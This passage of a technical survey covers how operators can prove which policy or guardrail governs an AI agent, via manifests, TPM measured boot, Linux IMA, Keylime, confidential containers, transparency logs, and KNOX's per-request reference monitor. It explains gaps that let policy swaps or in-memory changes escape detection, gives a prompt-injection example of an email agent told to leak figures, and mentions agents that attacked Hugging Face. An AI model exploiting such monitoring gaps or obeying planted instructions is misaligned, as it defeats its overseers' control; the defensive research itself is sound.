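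Splitting a prose policy into smaller formal checks makes the results more repeatable. *PolicyGuard* (2026) did this for contract reviews, and 97.0% of its decisions were identical across ten runs. But a person or program must translate the prose into those checks, which reintroduces the risk that they do not match the policy's meaning.

### What a commitment has to cover

A policy hash fixes only one of the things that determine a decision. To fix the rest, an organisation can write a manifest, a file that lists the hash or value of each component, and publish the manifest's hash as well. For a policy engine, the manifest should cover:

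- the rules, and the version and inputs of any tool that generated them
- the exact build of the engine, its plugins and the code that prepares requests for it
- the configuration, including the default answer, the response to undefined results and failed steps, and which operations must consult the engine
- every data file the rules read, such as the list of approved addresses

A model in place of the engine adds further items:

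- the weights, identified by a hash instead of a product name
- the complete prompt, including the order of the rules and any text a wrapper adds
- the temperature, random seed, reasoning effort and limit on the answer's length
- the software and type of hardware that run the model
- any classifier that selects which content the model sees
- the program that turns the model's answer into a decision

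A gateway that treats a model's unreadable answer as permission would enforce a very different policy from one that treats it as a refusal. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash returned malformed answers in about a fifth of its usable comparisons with rewritten policies. They propose that anyone who uses a model as a safety judge disclose how they parse its answers, the number of runs, the model version and the test date.

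A customer of a hosted model usually cannot hash its weights, so only the provider can make that part of the commitment. Rounding differences remain even with a complete manifest, unless the provider uses software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce identical outputs in this way. Otherwise the organisation can declare a procedure for handling variation, such as running the model three times and blocking the message if any run flags it. This makes wrongful approvals rarer, but it takes three times as much computing and blocks more harmless messages.

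A manifest identifies an engine whether or not it is faulty, so its hash would have matched throughout the months when Kata's file-copying rule was defective. The manifest becomes useful once someone finds the fault. A customer with a record of each guest's agent version and policy could have worked out in April 2026 which guests had been exposed, if they had heard about the fault. In May, Solar Designer discovered that the notice due on a public security mailing list in April had not appeared there.

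## What does measured boot show about the rules in force?

Measured boot supplies part of the evidence of what a particular machine loaded, which a published manifest does not show. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash in a record that later software can add to but not erase.

The record is kept in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor isolated from the main one. It has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), and software cannot write a value of its choice into them. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, a system for keeping cheats out of online games, give the only operation that updates such a register, called "extend":

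```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)
```

Here *m* is the new measurement, || joins two strings end to end, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so software that has added a measurement cannot remove it. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

### From power-on to the policy file

Suppose the mail gateway and its policy engine run on one server, and the kernel hashes the policy file before the engine loads it. (Real machines spread the measurements over several of the TPM's 24 registers, but one is enough to show the method.)

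```
R0 = 0
R1 = H(R0 || H(boot loader))      recorded by the firmware
R2 = H(R1 || H(kernel))           recorded by the boot loader
R3 = H(R2 || H(policy file))      recorded by the kernel
```

An altered kernel cannot prevent its hash from appearing in this record, because the boot loader extends the register with that hash before the kernel runs. But it could record a false hash for the policy file. The policy hash in the last line is therefore useful only to a verifier who recognises the kernel named in the line above.

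The three hashes cannot be recovered from *R3* alone, so the server also keeps an event log that lists them in order. The log needs no special protection because a verifier repeats the calculation from it, and the result will not equal *R3* if anyone has changed, dropped or reordered an entry.

The TPM reports the register to a remote verifier by producing a quote, a signature over the register's contents and the verifier's nonce. The signing key never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register from the log, and looks up each hash in its own list of good values. It also has to check the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM. Otherwise an operator could run a software imitation of the chip and give it whatever measurements the verifier expects.

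The code that makes the first measurement is not itself measured. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, explain that the chain should start from unchangeable code built into the processor. Devices such as the Raspberry Pi lack such code. They warn that plugging a TPM into one of these devices does not help much, because a kernel that may already be compromised would supply the measurements.

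Measured boot lets a machine start with any software and leaves the verifier to judge whether that software is acceptable. Secure boot instead has the machine itself check that each component has an approved signature, and stops the machine if one does not. An old kernel with known flaws can pass this check if its signature is still approved. Many computers use both methods, but measured boot is more useful to an outsider who doubts the operator, since the operator usually chooses which signatures its own machines accept.

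### A policy swapped and put back

Suppose that the administrator makes Tuesday's three-hour change by loading a lax policy file and later reloading the strict one. On Wednesday a verifier asks for a quote. The answer depends on what the kernel does when the engine reloads its rules:

| What the kernel records | Register on Wednesday | What the verifier concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Every reload | H(H(R3 \|\| H(lax)) \|\| H(strict)) | Somebody loaded a lax policy and later restored the strict one |
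| Only files it has not recorded before | H(R3 \|\| H(lax)) | The lax policy is still in force |
| No reloads | R3 | Nothing has changed since the machine started |

In the first case, the trace lasts as long as the machine stays on, and even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot remove it. The log gives the order of the loads but not their times. If the verifier also had a quote from Monday showing *R3*, the two quotes would show that the swap happened between them.

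In the third case the quote is genuine and fresh, but it shows only which policy the server loaded when it started.

Even the permanent trace disappears if the administrator restarts the server on Tuesday evening, because the register resets to zero and ends at *R3* again. A TPM includes a count of its restarts in each quote, so the verifier can see that the server restarted. To know what happened before the restart, the verifier would need a quote taken just beforehand, as it would with RATA before an authorised update. Red Hat uses the term "durable attestation" for storing such evidence so that auditors can replay it later.

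### Linux's record of what it loads

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measuring after the machine has started. Before a program runs or loads a shared library, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to its log and extends register 10 of the TPM. The log's first entry is a hash of the boot-stage registers, which links the log to the record of the boot.

IMA usually measures programs and libraries, not data such as a policy file, so an engineer has to add a rule that makes IMA measure the file when a program reads it. Even with that rule, IMA would miss some updates to the email policy. If OPA downloads a new bundle and keeps it only in memory, no file is opened and IMA has nothing to hash. The engine could extend a register itself each time it activates a bundle, but the verifier would then have to trust the engine to report its own rules accurately.

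Linux can measure the in-memory copy of one important set of rules, the SELinux policy. SELinux is a part of the kernel that limits what each program may do, whichever user runs it. On the mail server, it could prevent the agent from bypassing the gateway by connecting directly to an outside mail server. The kernel patch *selinux: include a consumer of the new IMA critical data hook* (Ramasubramanian, 2021) makes the kernel hash the active SELinux policy whenever somebody loads one. The log gets only the hash because the policy can be several megabytes long. Engineers have to turn the feature on with a startup setting and an IMA rule.

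The hash is of the policy as the kernel holds it, so it may not match the hash of any file the organisation published. To find the right value, a verifier has to load the expected policy into an identical kernel on a machine known to be safe, and hash it there. An organisation that publicly commits to an SELinux policy would therefore need to publish this hash as well as the file's, and update it for new kernels.

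Even a correct policy blocks nothing if SELinux is in permissive mode, which reports forbidden actions but allows them. A companion patch, Ramasubramanian's *selinux: measure state and policy capabilities* (2021), therefore records SELinux's settings as well. An earlier version of the patch lists what a verifier should typically require, including that SELinux is initialised, enabled and enforcing. Ramasubramanian notes that these checks should run on a different machine from the one being checked.

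By default, IMA behaves as described in the second row of the table. Extending a TPM register is slow, so IMA skips a value that it has already recorded. *IMA: support for duplicate measurement records* (2021), a patch discussed on the kernel mailing list, explains that if a record changes from version 1 to version 2 and back, IMA does not log the return, so an outside verifier wrongly concludes that version 2 is current.

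For the administrator on Tuesday, this produces a false alarm, but the result is worse when the older version is more permissive. Suppose version 1 of a policy allows a former partner's domain, and an authorised update to version 2 removes it. If somebody then goes back to version 1, the log still ends with version 2, so the verifier's check passes. Once both versions are in the log, anyone who can load policies can switch between them repeatedly without adding an entry.

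The patch added a build option that makes IMA record repeats, but it is off by default. Without it, IMA can also miss changes to SELinux's enforcing switch. In an August correction to the test script *ima_selinux.sh*, Zohar (2026) explained that the test flips the switch to force a new log entry, which appears only with this option enabled. The first version of the correction would have marked the test as passed on kernels without the option. Vorel (2026), replying on the same mailing list, preferred to mark it as not applicable because the kernel's behaviour had not been tested.

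IMA's own rules are another weakness, because they decide what the log contains. An administrator who could drop the rule for SELinux would keep every later policy load out of the log. Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* describes a remedy in which the kernel accepts IMA rules only if they carry a trusted signature. The remedy is partial because whoever holds the signing key can still sign rules that leave SELinux out.

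### Changes in memory

A load-time hash describes a file at the moment the machine loaded it. An attacker who later alters the program in memory leaves the file, the log and the register unchanged.

Gedela and Yaswanth tested their system, which refuses a player access to a game unless the computer's quote and IMA log pass its checks. It caught every case in 500 sessions with deliberate tampering, but they used only kinds of tampering that the design covers, such as replacing a program file or cutting entries from the log. They then attacked their own demonstration game in six ways. The system blocked the four attacks on files or on the attestation protocol, all within about 15 seconds. The other two attacks succeeded by changing the running game's memory. One used a debugger, and the other placed new code in memory that was not backed by a file. An attacker could use the same methods to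 change the approved domains inside a running policy engine.

IMA also misses some code that does come from files. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers about two such problems in 2025. The first is that IMA measures a script when someone runs it directly, but if they pass it to an interpreter as an argument, IMA measures only the interpreter, which is on every list of approved programs. Measuring every file that an interpreter reads would catch the script, but Wang expected the slowdown to be unbearable. The second is that IMA measures each file only once, so if an old, vulnerable program ran before an update replaced it, somebody can start the old version again and IMA will not log it until the machine restarts.

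Measurement can also continue after the program has started. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique, developed with the US National Security Agency, that periodically inspects running software. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment, treats the states of stored and running software as separate layers, each with its own evidence.

A recent attempt is Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*. It works inside TrustZone, the hardware-isolated area of many phone and embedded processors. PDRIMA hashes the isolated kernel and its applications when they load, and logs sensitive calls between them. It also repeats the hash of a long-running component once a set interval has passed:

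```
measure again if   T_current − T_last > interval
```

If the new hash differs from the original, PDRIMA blocks the call in progress or raises an alert. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, PDRIMA lengthened the isolated system's startup from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Loading a small application took 63 milliseconds without PDRIMA, 80 with measurement, and 88 with measurement and a comparison of the hash against an approved value. These delays are tolerable because most applications load once.

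PDRIMA's repeated check covers only the parts of a program that should never change, such as its code. A list of approved domains stored as ordinary data can change legitimately, so it has no fixed hash to check against, and PDRIMA would miss the administrator's edit. Mao and Chang also exclude TOCTOU attacks from their threat model, so PDRIMA is not designed to stop the kind of change between checks that RATA was built to expose.

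PDRIMA makes its own rules harder to change than IMA does. PDRIMA's rules are part of the isolated kernel's image, so changing one means rebuilding and re-signing the kernel. This is the frozen-rules approach applied to the measuring system, where it is less of a drawback because the rules about what to measure seldom need an emergency change.

### Measuring the measurer

A program that inspects memory can itself be corrupted, and then it reports whatever the attacker wants. Rowe (2016) finds in *Principles of Layered Attestation* that, because of this risk, the order of the measurements is critical.

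His example is a company network that admits a computer only after a virus scan. One trusted component measures the virus checker, another measures the kernel, and the virus checker scans the rest of the system. If the scan comes first, an attacker can corrupt the virus checker months ahead, let it report a clean system, and restore it just before the trusted component measures it, so that every measurement looks good. If the virus checker and the kernel are both measured before the scan, the attacker has to corrupt one of them in the short interval between its measurement and the scan, or corrupt one of the trusted components beneath them.

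Rowe proves a general version. For a component *t*, define:

```
D1(t) = the components that measure t, and those they depend on to run correctly
D2(t) = the components that do the same for the members of D1(t)
```

Suppose everything in *D1(t)* was measured before *t* and no measurement showed a problem, yet *t* was corrupt. Then the attacker either corrupted something in *D1(t)* after its own measurement or corrupted something in *D2(t)*. Rowe calls this result "recent or deep". It does not rule out such attacks, but it means the attacker must be quick or must reach a better-protected layer.

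The proof assumes that an honest measurer always recognises corruption. Load-time hashing falls well short of that, as the attacks on the demonstration game show. The period that counts as "recent" can also be long. On an ordinary Linux server, the boot loader measures the kernel once, at startup, and IMA then depends on that kernel for every later entry. If the server has been running for 90 days, an attacker has had 90 days to corrupt the kernel after its measurement. Restarting the server every night would shorten the interval to a day, but it would also clear the registers each time.

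A verifier also has to know that the measurements really happened in the right order, which a quote may not show. If all the components extend one register, a corrupted virus checker can add the expected values itself and make it appear that the trusted components did their work. Giving each component its own register prevents this impersonation but loses the order, because nothing connects entries in different registers. Rowe's solution is to nest the quotes. The lowest layer's quote goes into the next layer's registers before that layer records anything, and so on upwards.

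Nested quotes establish the order in which components recorded their measurements, which can differ from the order in which they took them. Rowe therefore also assumes that each uncorrupted component records only its latest measurement and measures again whenever a layer below it has done so. He considers these assumptions hard to guarantee on an ordinary operating system. The design also needs a separate register for each component, and a hardware TPM usually can't provide that many.

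*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking the application that sends work to an isolated environment, has the same issue. IMA measures the SELinux policy files at startup, and SELinux then ensures that only one trusted program can use the TPM's signing functions. The protocol has a computer-checked security proof, but the design assumes that nobody changes or disables the SELinux policy after startup. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider with limited access. But if the attacker could be the operator who administers the machine, the design assumes much of what an outsider would want to find out.

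### Keylime and the list of good values

Keylime is the best-known open-source system for checking many machines in this way. An agent on each machine sends quotes and IMA logs to a remote verifier, which compares every log entry with a list of approved hashes and raises an alarm if any entry does not match.

Attestation can detect unapproved software within seconds. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes using Keylime in a cloud that rents out whole physical servers. A customer can run the verifier itself, and a new server stays in a network "airlock" until its software passes. Attestation added about 25% to the time needed to prepare a server. When a running server later violated its list of approved software, Keylime detected the violation in under a second, and the system cut the server off from the others after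 about three seconds. In a separate test by Thijsman and colleagues, the verifier reported a machine that had started with an unknown kernel within 7 seconds.

A mail gateway that decides 50 requests a second would still make 150 decisions in three seconds, and measurement cannot reverse them. The three-second figure also applies only to changes that produce a log entry.

Keeping the list correct has proved harder than checking it. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, an older page of its documentation, a single measured file missing from the list puts a machine into a failed state. An ordinary software update can therefore look like an attack. In a 2025 case study of Keylime, which Sasaki and colleagues summarise, Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms and that five weaknesses let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. Generating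 the list of approved hashes dynamically reduced both problems.

Suppose a security update replaces 40 files on each of three mail servers over a day. The verifier needs the 40 new hashes before the first server installs the update, or it will raise alarms about healthy servers. It has to keep the 40 old hashes until the last server has finished. It should then delete them, or a server that goes back to the vulnerable files will pass. Even then, the verifier will miss a server that had already logged the old files and runs them again before it restarts, because IMA adds no new entry.

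Keylime lets staff list paths that the verifier will not check, and staff who receive many false alarms may start to exempt the directories that cause them. Wang found that this can also hide programs that later run outside those directories. When a program first runs from an exempt directory, IMA logs it, but Keylime ignores the entry. If somebody then moves the program elsewhere on the same file system, IMA treats it as already measured and does not log it again when it runs.

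Keylime's current documentation, *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, recommends creating the list on an encrypted computer permanently cut off from the internet. This is sound advice but hard to combine with frequent updates. Two Red Hat engineers, Sturmann and Peters (2025), wrote in *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* that attestation still needs easier ways to generate lists and handle updates, among other things, to become feasible. Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck (2026) reviewed 110 publications in *Evolution of Remote Attestation* and reported that adoption remains limited in systems that check a device's condition before granting access, even though attestation has an obvious use there.

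An outside customer may care about one policy file and one engine, but a quote will convince her only if she can also recognise the hashes of the firmware, the kernel and everything else that could have interfered with them. The easiest place to get those hashes is the operator she is checking. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues avoid relying on the operator for their firmware's hash by publishing the source code and making the build deterministic, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same bytes and can compute the expected hash independently. An operator could do the same for a policy engine, but it would have to do so for each new version and keep the old versions available for as long as anyone might want to check an old quote.

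## Can one attestation cover everything a system does afterwards?

Measured boot gives an outside customer a long list of hashes to recognise, and no evidence about anything that happens after the last entry. Another approach checks a machine once, when it starts, and fixes then what it may do for as long as it runs. This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects running code from the rest of the machine and can attest to that code. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design, which is the basis of Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft cloud service.

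### How a virtual machine attests

Suppose the email company rents a cloud server and runs its mail gateway and policy engine in a guest virtual machine, as with Kata. Normally the cloud provider's host software can read and change the guest's memory. Parma uses AMD's SEV-SNP, in which the main chip's memory controllers encrypt each guest's memory. A security processor on the same chip manages the keys, and the host's software has no access to them. The hardware also prevents the host from restoring an old copy of a memory page or rearranging pages.

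While the host loads the guest, the security processor hashes everything the host puts into its memory. The guest can later ask the processor for a signed report. The signing key comes from secrets unique to the chip, and AMD's certificates show that it belongs to a genuine AMD processor. Three fields of the report matter here:

| Field | Who fills it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The security processor, during launch | Identifies the software the guest started with |
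| Host data (256 bits) | The host, at launch, after which nobody can change it | Holds the hash of a policy |
| Report data (512 bits) | The guest, each time it asks for a report | Holds a nonce or the hash of a public key |

If the guest creates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the last field, a verifier who accepts the report can encrypt a message that only this guest can read. A customer can therefore keep its data encrypted and instruct a key-management service to release the decryption key only to a guest with the right measurement and policy hash. A guest with last year's email rules would not receive the key to the contracts it was supposed to send.

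### The argument by induction

The guest's applications run in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. The host decides when to start them and sends requests to a guest agent like Kata's. A dishonest host could start the right containers, wait until the customer's data arrives, and then have the agent start another container that leaks the data. The report would have been accurate when the verifier read it, and a newer report would come too late to prevent the leak.

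Parma's remedy is an execution policy, a list of the actions that the guest agent may take. It covers 17 kinds of action, including attaching a disk, starting a container, running a command inside one and reading its logs. The policy takes effect in four steps:

1. The customer writes the policy, in OPA's language, and computes its hash.
2. The host puts the hash in the host data field and sends the policy to the guest.
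3. The guest agent hashes the policy it received and compares the result with the field.
4. Before every later action, the agent consults the policy, and it refuses anything that the policy does not allow.

The verifier will detect it if the host puts a different hash in the field, and the agent will detect it if the host uses the right hash but sends a different policy.

For the email service, the execution policy would name two containers, one for the gateway and one for the engine. For each container, it would list the hashes of the file layers in order, the starting command and the environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts). If the email rules are in one of those layers, the hash of the execution policy also fixes the rules, the build of the engine and much of its configuration.

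Johnson and colleagues then argue by induction. A proof by induction shows that something is true at the start and that every step keeps it true, so it remains true after any number of steps. Call a state of the guest acceptable if every container in it is one that the customer chose, with the settings the customer chose. Let *S(0)* be the state at launch and *S(n)* the state after *n* actions:

```
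Premise 1:   S(0) is acceptable, and the report measures it
Premise 2:   the agent carries out an action only if the policy permits it
Premise 3:   if S(n) is acceptable and the policy permits the action,
             S(n+1) is acceptable
Conclusion:  S(n) is acceptable for every n
```

If the premises are true, one report covers the guest's entire lifetime. To add a second domain on Tuesday, the administrator would have to run a command inside the engine's container or replace its files, and the agent would refuse both. Parma thus prevents a change that RATA and measured boot can at best reveal afterwards.

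The policy itself slows programs only slightly. Johnson and colleagues report that programs ran 0–26% slower in the protected guest than outside it, with a mean of 13% on SPEC2017, a standard set of processor tests. Almost all of the slowdown comes from AMD's isolation, and the execution policy accounts for less than 1%. One SPEC2017 program that reads a lot of data was 38% slower, which is outside the 0–26% range. A server answering requests to a machine-learning model lost 26% of its speed to the isolation and another 1% to Parma.

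Like any frozen rules, the policy is inflexible. When a container needs a security update, the customer has to write a new execution policy, start a new guest and change every instruction that releases keys to the old hash. Johnson and colleagues leave it to future research to find a way to allow more flexibility without losing the proof.

### What each premise assumes

Johnson and colleagues argue the induction in one paragraph and don't give a computer-checked proof. They write that they designed the enforcement points carefully to preserve the guest's security. The conclusion therefore depends on the quality of the guest agent's code and of each customer's policy.

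The second premise fails if the guest agent skips a check or misinterprets a request, as happened with the Kata faults in a very similar design. The premise also covers only actions that the host requests through the guest agent, and a guest's state can change in other ways. Suppose the policy engine in the second container downloads a new bundle of rules every 20 seconds. Each download changes which messages the email company's agent may send, but it is ordinary network traffic, so the guest agent has nothing to approve. The attested hash would still match even if the rules changed completely. To benefit from Parma, the company would have to build its rules into the container and turn the downloads off. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the gateway by sending it a malformed message, which would not go through the guest agent.

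Stored data is another gap. Parma encrypts the guest's writable disk and detects blocks that the host has altered, but if the host saves an old block and restores it later, the block still passes the check. If the engine kept its approved domains on that disk, the host could restore the list from before the company removed a former partner. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A tree of hashes over the whole disk would fix it, but they consider the overhead very high because every write would require updates all the way up the tree.

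The third premise concerns the policy the customer wrote. If that policy permits a command prompt inside the gateway's container, perhaps for debugging, the host can open one and change anything accessible from it, while the agent follows the policy exactly. Permitted actions that are safe individually can also be harmful together. For example, attaching a second approved disk at the same place as the first could hide the first one's files. Parma's policies can therefore depend on earlier actions, and the sample rule forbids attaching a disk where another is already attached.

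*Confidential Container Groups*, a 2024 article by Johnson, Volos and colleagues on the same design, calls the result a "security invariant" and adds two caveats. Parma cannot protect users from a faulty or malicious container that the customer has included in its own policy. The attestation is worthwhile only if people check that the report matches a guest and a policy they accept. People who send confidential documents to the email agent would have to read the email company's execution policy, or have someone they trust read it.

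### The machine that Azure supplies

The first premise requires a verifier to know what the launch measurement represents. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined whether customers of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's confidential computing services can know what it represents. For Azure's confidential containers, they found that the hardware report is genuine and contains the policy's hash. But Microsoft supplies the utility machine, which consists of the guest's operating system and guest agent, and customers cannot replace it. Because it is closed source, nobody outside Microsoft can build it and recompute the measurement.

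The customer can therefore confirm which policy the utility machine received, but has to trust Microsoft's assurance that the machine enforces it, even though Parma was meant to remove the need to trust the cloud provider. Microsoft researchers published Parma's policy code, but that helps a verifier only if she can connect the code to the measured machine.

None of the five services in the study let a customer verify everything. Amazon publishes its guest firmware, so customers can reproduce its measurement, which doesn't include the operating system. Google's firmware is closed, and customers can only compare its hash with a value Google provides. Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for these limits, including legal duties to give governments access to data and the practical difficulty of letting customers supply firmware. Some customers also worry more about the other companies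 in a joint project than about the cloud provider.

They conclude that such services are, strictly speaking, superfluous. That is right for a customer who distrusts the provider as a company, but the services have some value for one who fears a dishonest technician or an intruder. Someone who controls a single host cannot read the guest's memory, and cannot substitute a different utility machine without changing the measurement. To deceive the customer, they would also need Microsoft to approve the substitute.

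Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* describes how the company gives that approval. Its attestation service issues a token that labels the utility machine "azure-compliant-uvm" and includes an endorsement of the machine's launch measurement. In the sample token, the endorsed value matches the measurement from the hardware. This confirms Microsoft's approval, but that approval comes from the party that Eisoldt and colleagues say the customer should not have to trust.

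Microsoft has since moved towards letting outsiders audit its software. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a presentation by Azure's chief technology officer, describes a plan to combine reproducible builds with a public record of signed releases, so that customers' auditors can find out what is running. The record, called Signing Transparency, is now generally available, but Microsoft currently limits verification to specific Microsoft services. Its documentation includes a sample entry that links the measurements of a service on Confidential Container Instances to a version of the service's source code. A similar entry for the utility machine, with source code that auditors could read and build, would answer most of the objection.

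### Public logs of approved software

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove or alter any without detection. Microsoft's log, like most, uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. With four entries whose hashes are *h1* to *h4*:

```
root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )
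```

The operator signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, it supplies *h4* and *H(h1 || h2)*, and anyone can recompute the root and check the signature. A proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, adds a public log to attestation. As Apple described the system at its launch in 2024, the company records the measurement of every production release in the log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the iPhone obtains attestations from Apple's servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it.

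Without the log, Apple could approve a release that kept a copy of each request, and use it only on the servers that handled one journalist's questions. The attestation would be valid, and nobody else would encounter that release. With the log, the journalist's phone won't send requests to those servers unless Apple adds the release to the list that everyone sees. Apple can still change its software, but it can't secretly use different software for one user.

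This works only if everyone sees the same list. An operator could show different people different versions of a log, so independent observers need to compare the signed roots they receive. A log also keeps its old entries, so the phone needs another rule for refusing outdated releases with known flaws. An entry doesn't guarantee that the software behaves well, so somebody still has to inspect it. Apple's users also depend on Apple for the chips that sign the attestations.

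Logs are programs and can have faults. *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025) reports on a three-month assessment of Microsoft's service by IOActive, an outside security company. IOActive found one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft resolved during the assessment, and three minor points. It also notes that some of the log's assurances depend on the hardware beneath it.

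The email company could log its policies in the same way. If its customers accepted only guests whose execution policy appeared in the log, the company could no longer commit to both a strict policy and a lax one, then reveal whichever suited the question.

### Reading the policy behind a digest

Even with a log, a verifier may see only a digest (a hash) of the policy. If the email company updates its gateway from version 5.1 to 5.2, the digest changes whether or not the company also allows the host to open a command prompt. The verifier can tell only that the policy is not the one on her list. For every update, she must either accept a new digest from the company without knowing what the policy permits or read the whole policy.

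Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose a remedy for policies that Kata's genpolicy tool has generated. Such a policy consists of a rule template, which is the same for everyone using a given version, followed by data for one deployment. The verifier receives the policy along with the hardware report, and a checking program does the following:

1. It verifies the hardware report.
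2. It hashes the policy and confirms that the result matches the digest in the report.
3. It hashes the template separately and looks for the result in a list of approved templates.
4. It reads the deployment's data and reports which container images and commands the policy permits, and whether debugging is on.

The verifier can then set her own conditions, such as "an approved template, no debugging, and only these two images". She would need to add one new image to her list for the update to version 5.2. A policy that also permitted a command prompt would fail her conditions because the extra command would appear in the results. If the template is not on the approved list, the program reports this and the verifier decides whether to accept it.

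TrustMee delivers the checking program with the evidence, or provides a location to download it from, so that verifiers need not write new code for every platform. Without further safeguards, an attacker could supply a program that approves everything. TrustMee adds the program's hash and its signer's public key to the result, and the verifier decides which programs or signers to trust. TrustMee also runs the program in a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to the verifier's machine.

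The extra isolation adds little time for some hardware. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues found that checking a report from Intel's TDX or SGX was 3–7% faster than with the existing tool they extended, mostly because they used a better library. Checking an AMD report took 3.67 times as long as with the existing tool. This fell to 1.47 times, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds, when the verifier's machine did the cryptography outside the sandbox. They did not compare the speed of the policy check with an alternative, because the existing tool had no such check.

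An approved checking program or template can still be wrong. Genpolicy's weak storage rules could have passed this check until somebody removed them from the approved list. TrustMee shows the verifier what the policy permits but not whether the guest agent enforces it, so the second premise of the induction still needs separate evidence.

### A new policy for every request

A policy that stays fixed for as long as a guest runs suits a mail gateway better than an AI agent. An agent that might be asked to do almost anything needs a policy that permits almost anything, so proof that it complied would mean little. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) instead derives a narrow policy for each request and attests to how it was derived. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. A regulator there needs evidence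 of how a model behaved, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret.

Suppose a user asks the email agent to summarise a sales report and send the summary to Priya. KNOX first gives the request to a planner, a language model that has not yet seen the report or any other outside material. The planner lists the expected tool calls in order: read the report, then send an email to priya@example.org. KNOX adds the system calls that those tools need (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file), the regulations that apply, and conditions for stopping. It then signs a hash that ties this policy to its sources:

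```
H(prompt, tool and system-call list, regulations, expected calls, checks)
```

A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. A reference monitor compares each proposed tool call with the next one in the plan and allows it only if the tool, its inputs and its position all match. If the sales report contains a hidden instruction to send the figures to a stranger, the executor may try to obey it, but the address won't match the plan, so the monitor will block the message. All of this runs in protected areas of an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. KNOX records the decisions in a chain of hashes, and one hardware report covers the whole chain.

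Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three small open models as executors. They prepared 400 cases involving simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack, and ran them singly and in groups, with up to six agents working at once. For tool calls, system calls requested through tools, and stop conditions, the monitor blocked every violation and allowed every permitted action. Compliance with privacy law was harder to enforce because another language model had to judge it. The monitor blocked all the unlawful disclosures with two of the executors and 81.8% of them with the third, Gemma-3-12B. It allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. The checks added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of the protected hardware.

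The perfect scores are to be expected from an exact comparison of hashes. They show that the code works, but not how often a planner can predict the right calls for real work. An agent asked to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice cannot know the address before it opens the invoice, so an exact plan is impossible. The test services returned placeholder answers, which avoids much of this difficulty. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor may block harmless actions, since in a sandbox the share of blocked actions is itself useful to a regulator. An office that depended on the agent would tolerate fewer blocked actions. The signature also proves only that a particular planner produced the policy from a particular prompt. If the planner misunderstood the user, KNOX would still enforce the resulting policy and attest to it.

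A tool can also make system calls that the monitor never sees. In a separate test of 100 forbidden system calls, some hidden in this way, the monitor alone stopped 74%. Filters in the operating system's kernel, set from the same policy, stopped the rest. But the hardware report covers the kernel as it was at launch, and KNOX installs these filters later, for each request. Duddu and colleagues concede that the report alone cannot show that the filters were installed. They propose, as future work, recording the filters in one of the processor's measurement registers.

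The omission matters for one of their examples. They suggest that KNOX could have contained an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face by denying it network access in the kernel. They also suggest that verifiers could have confirmed afterwards that the kernel enforced this. Until the report covers the filters, a verifier could confirm that the policy denied network access, but would have to trust the guest software to have applied it.

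### Trust in the hardware

Every argument in this section starts from a report that a chip has signed, so it fails if the chip's protection fails. Parma's threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and KNOX does not eliminate them. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that weakened trust in the TEEs now in use. Intel and AMD answered that they did not design these products to resist attacks requiring physical access to a machine. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and say that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers have added defences.

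How much this exclusion matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. An email company that rents servers from a large cloud provider may be satisfied with locked buildings and staff checks, because it fears outsiders. The exclusion makes the report much less useful to a regulator investigating the provider, because the provider's employees can open any of the machines.

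## Can each decision carry its own proof?

KNOX's single hardware report covers a whole chain of decisions, but a customer may want evidence that the declared safeguard checked the one answer she just received.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for people who use an agent that somebody else runs. The developer says a guardrail (a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls) moderates the agent, but wants to keep the agent's prompts and code secret. Users therefore can't see whether the guardrail runs.

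Their system makes public only the part that users need to check:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside an open-source wrapper program, through which everything entering or leaving the agent must pass.
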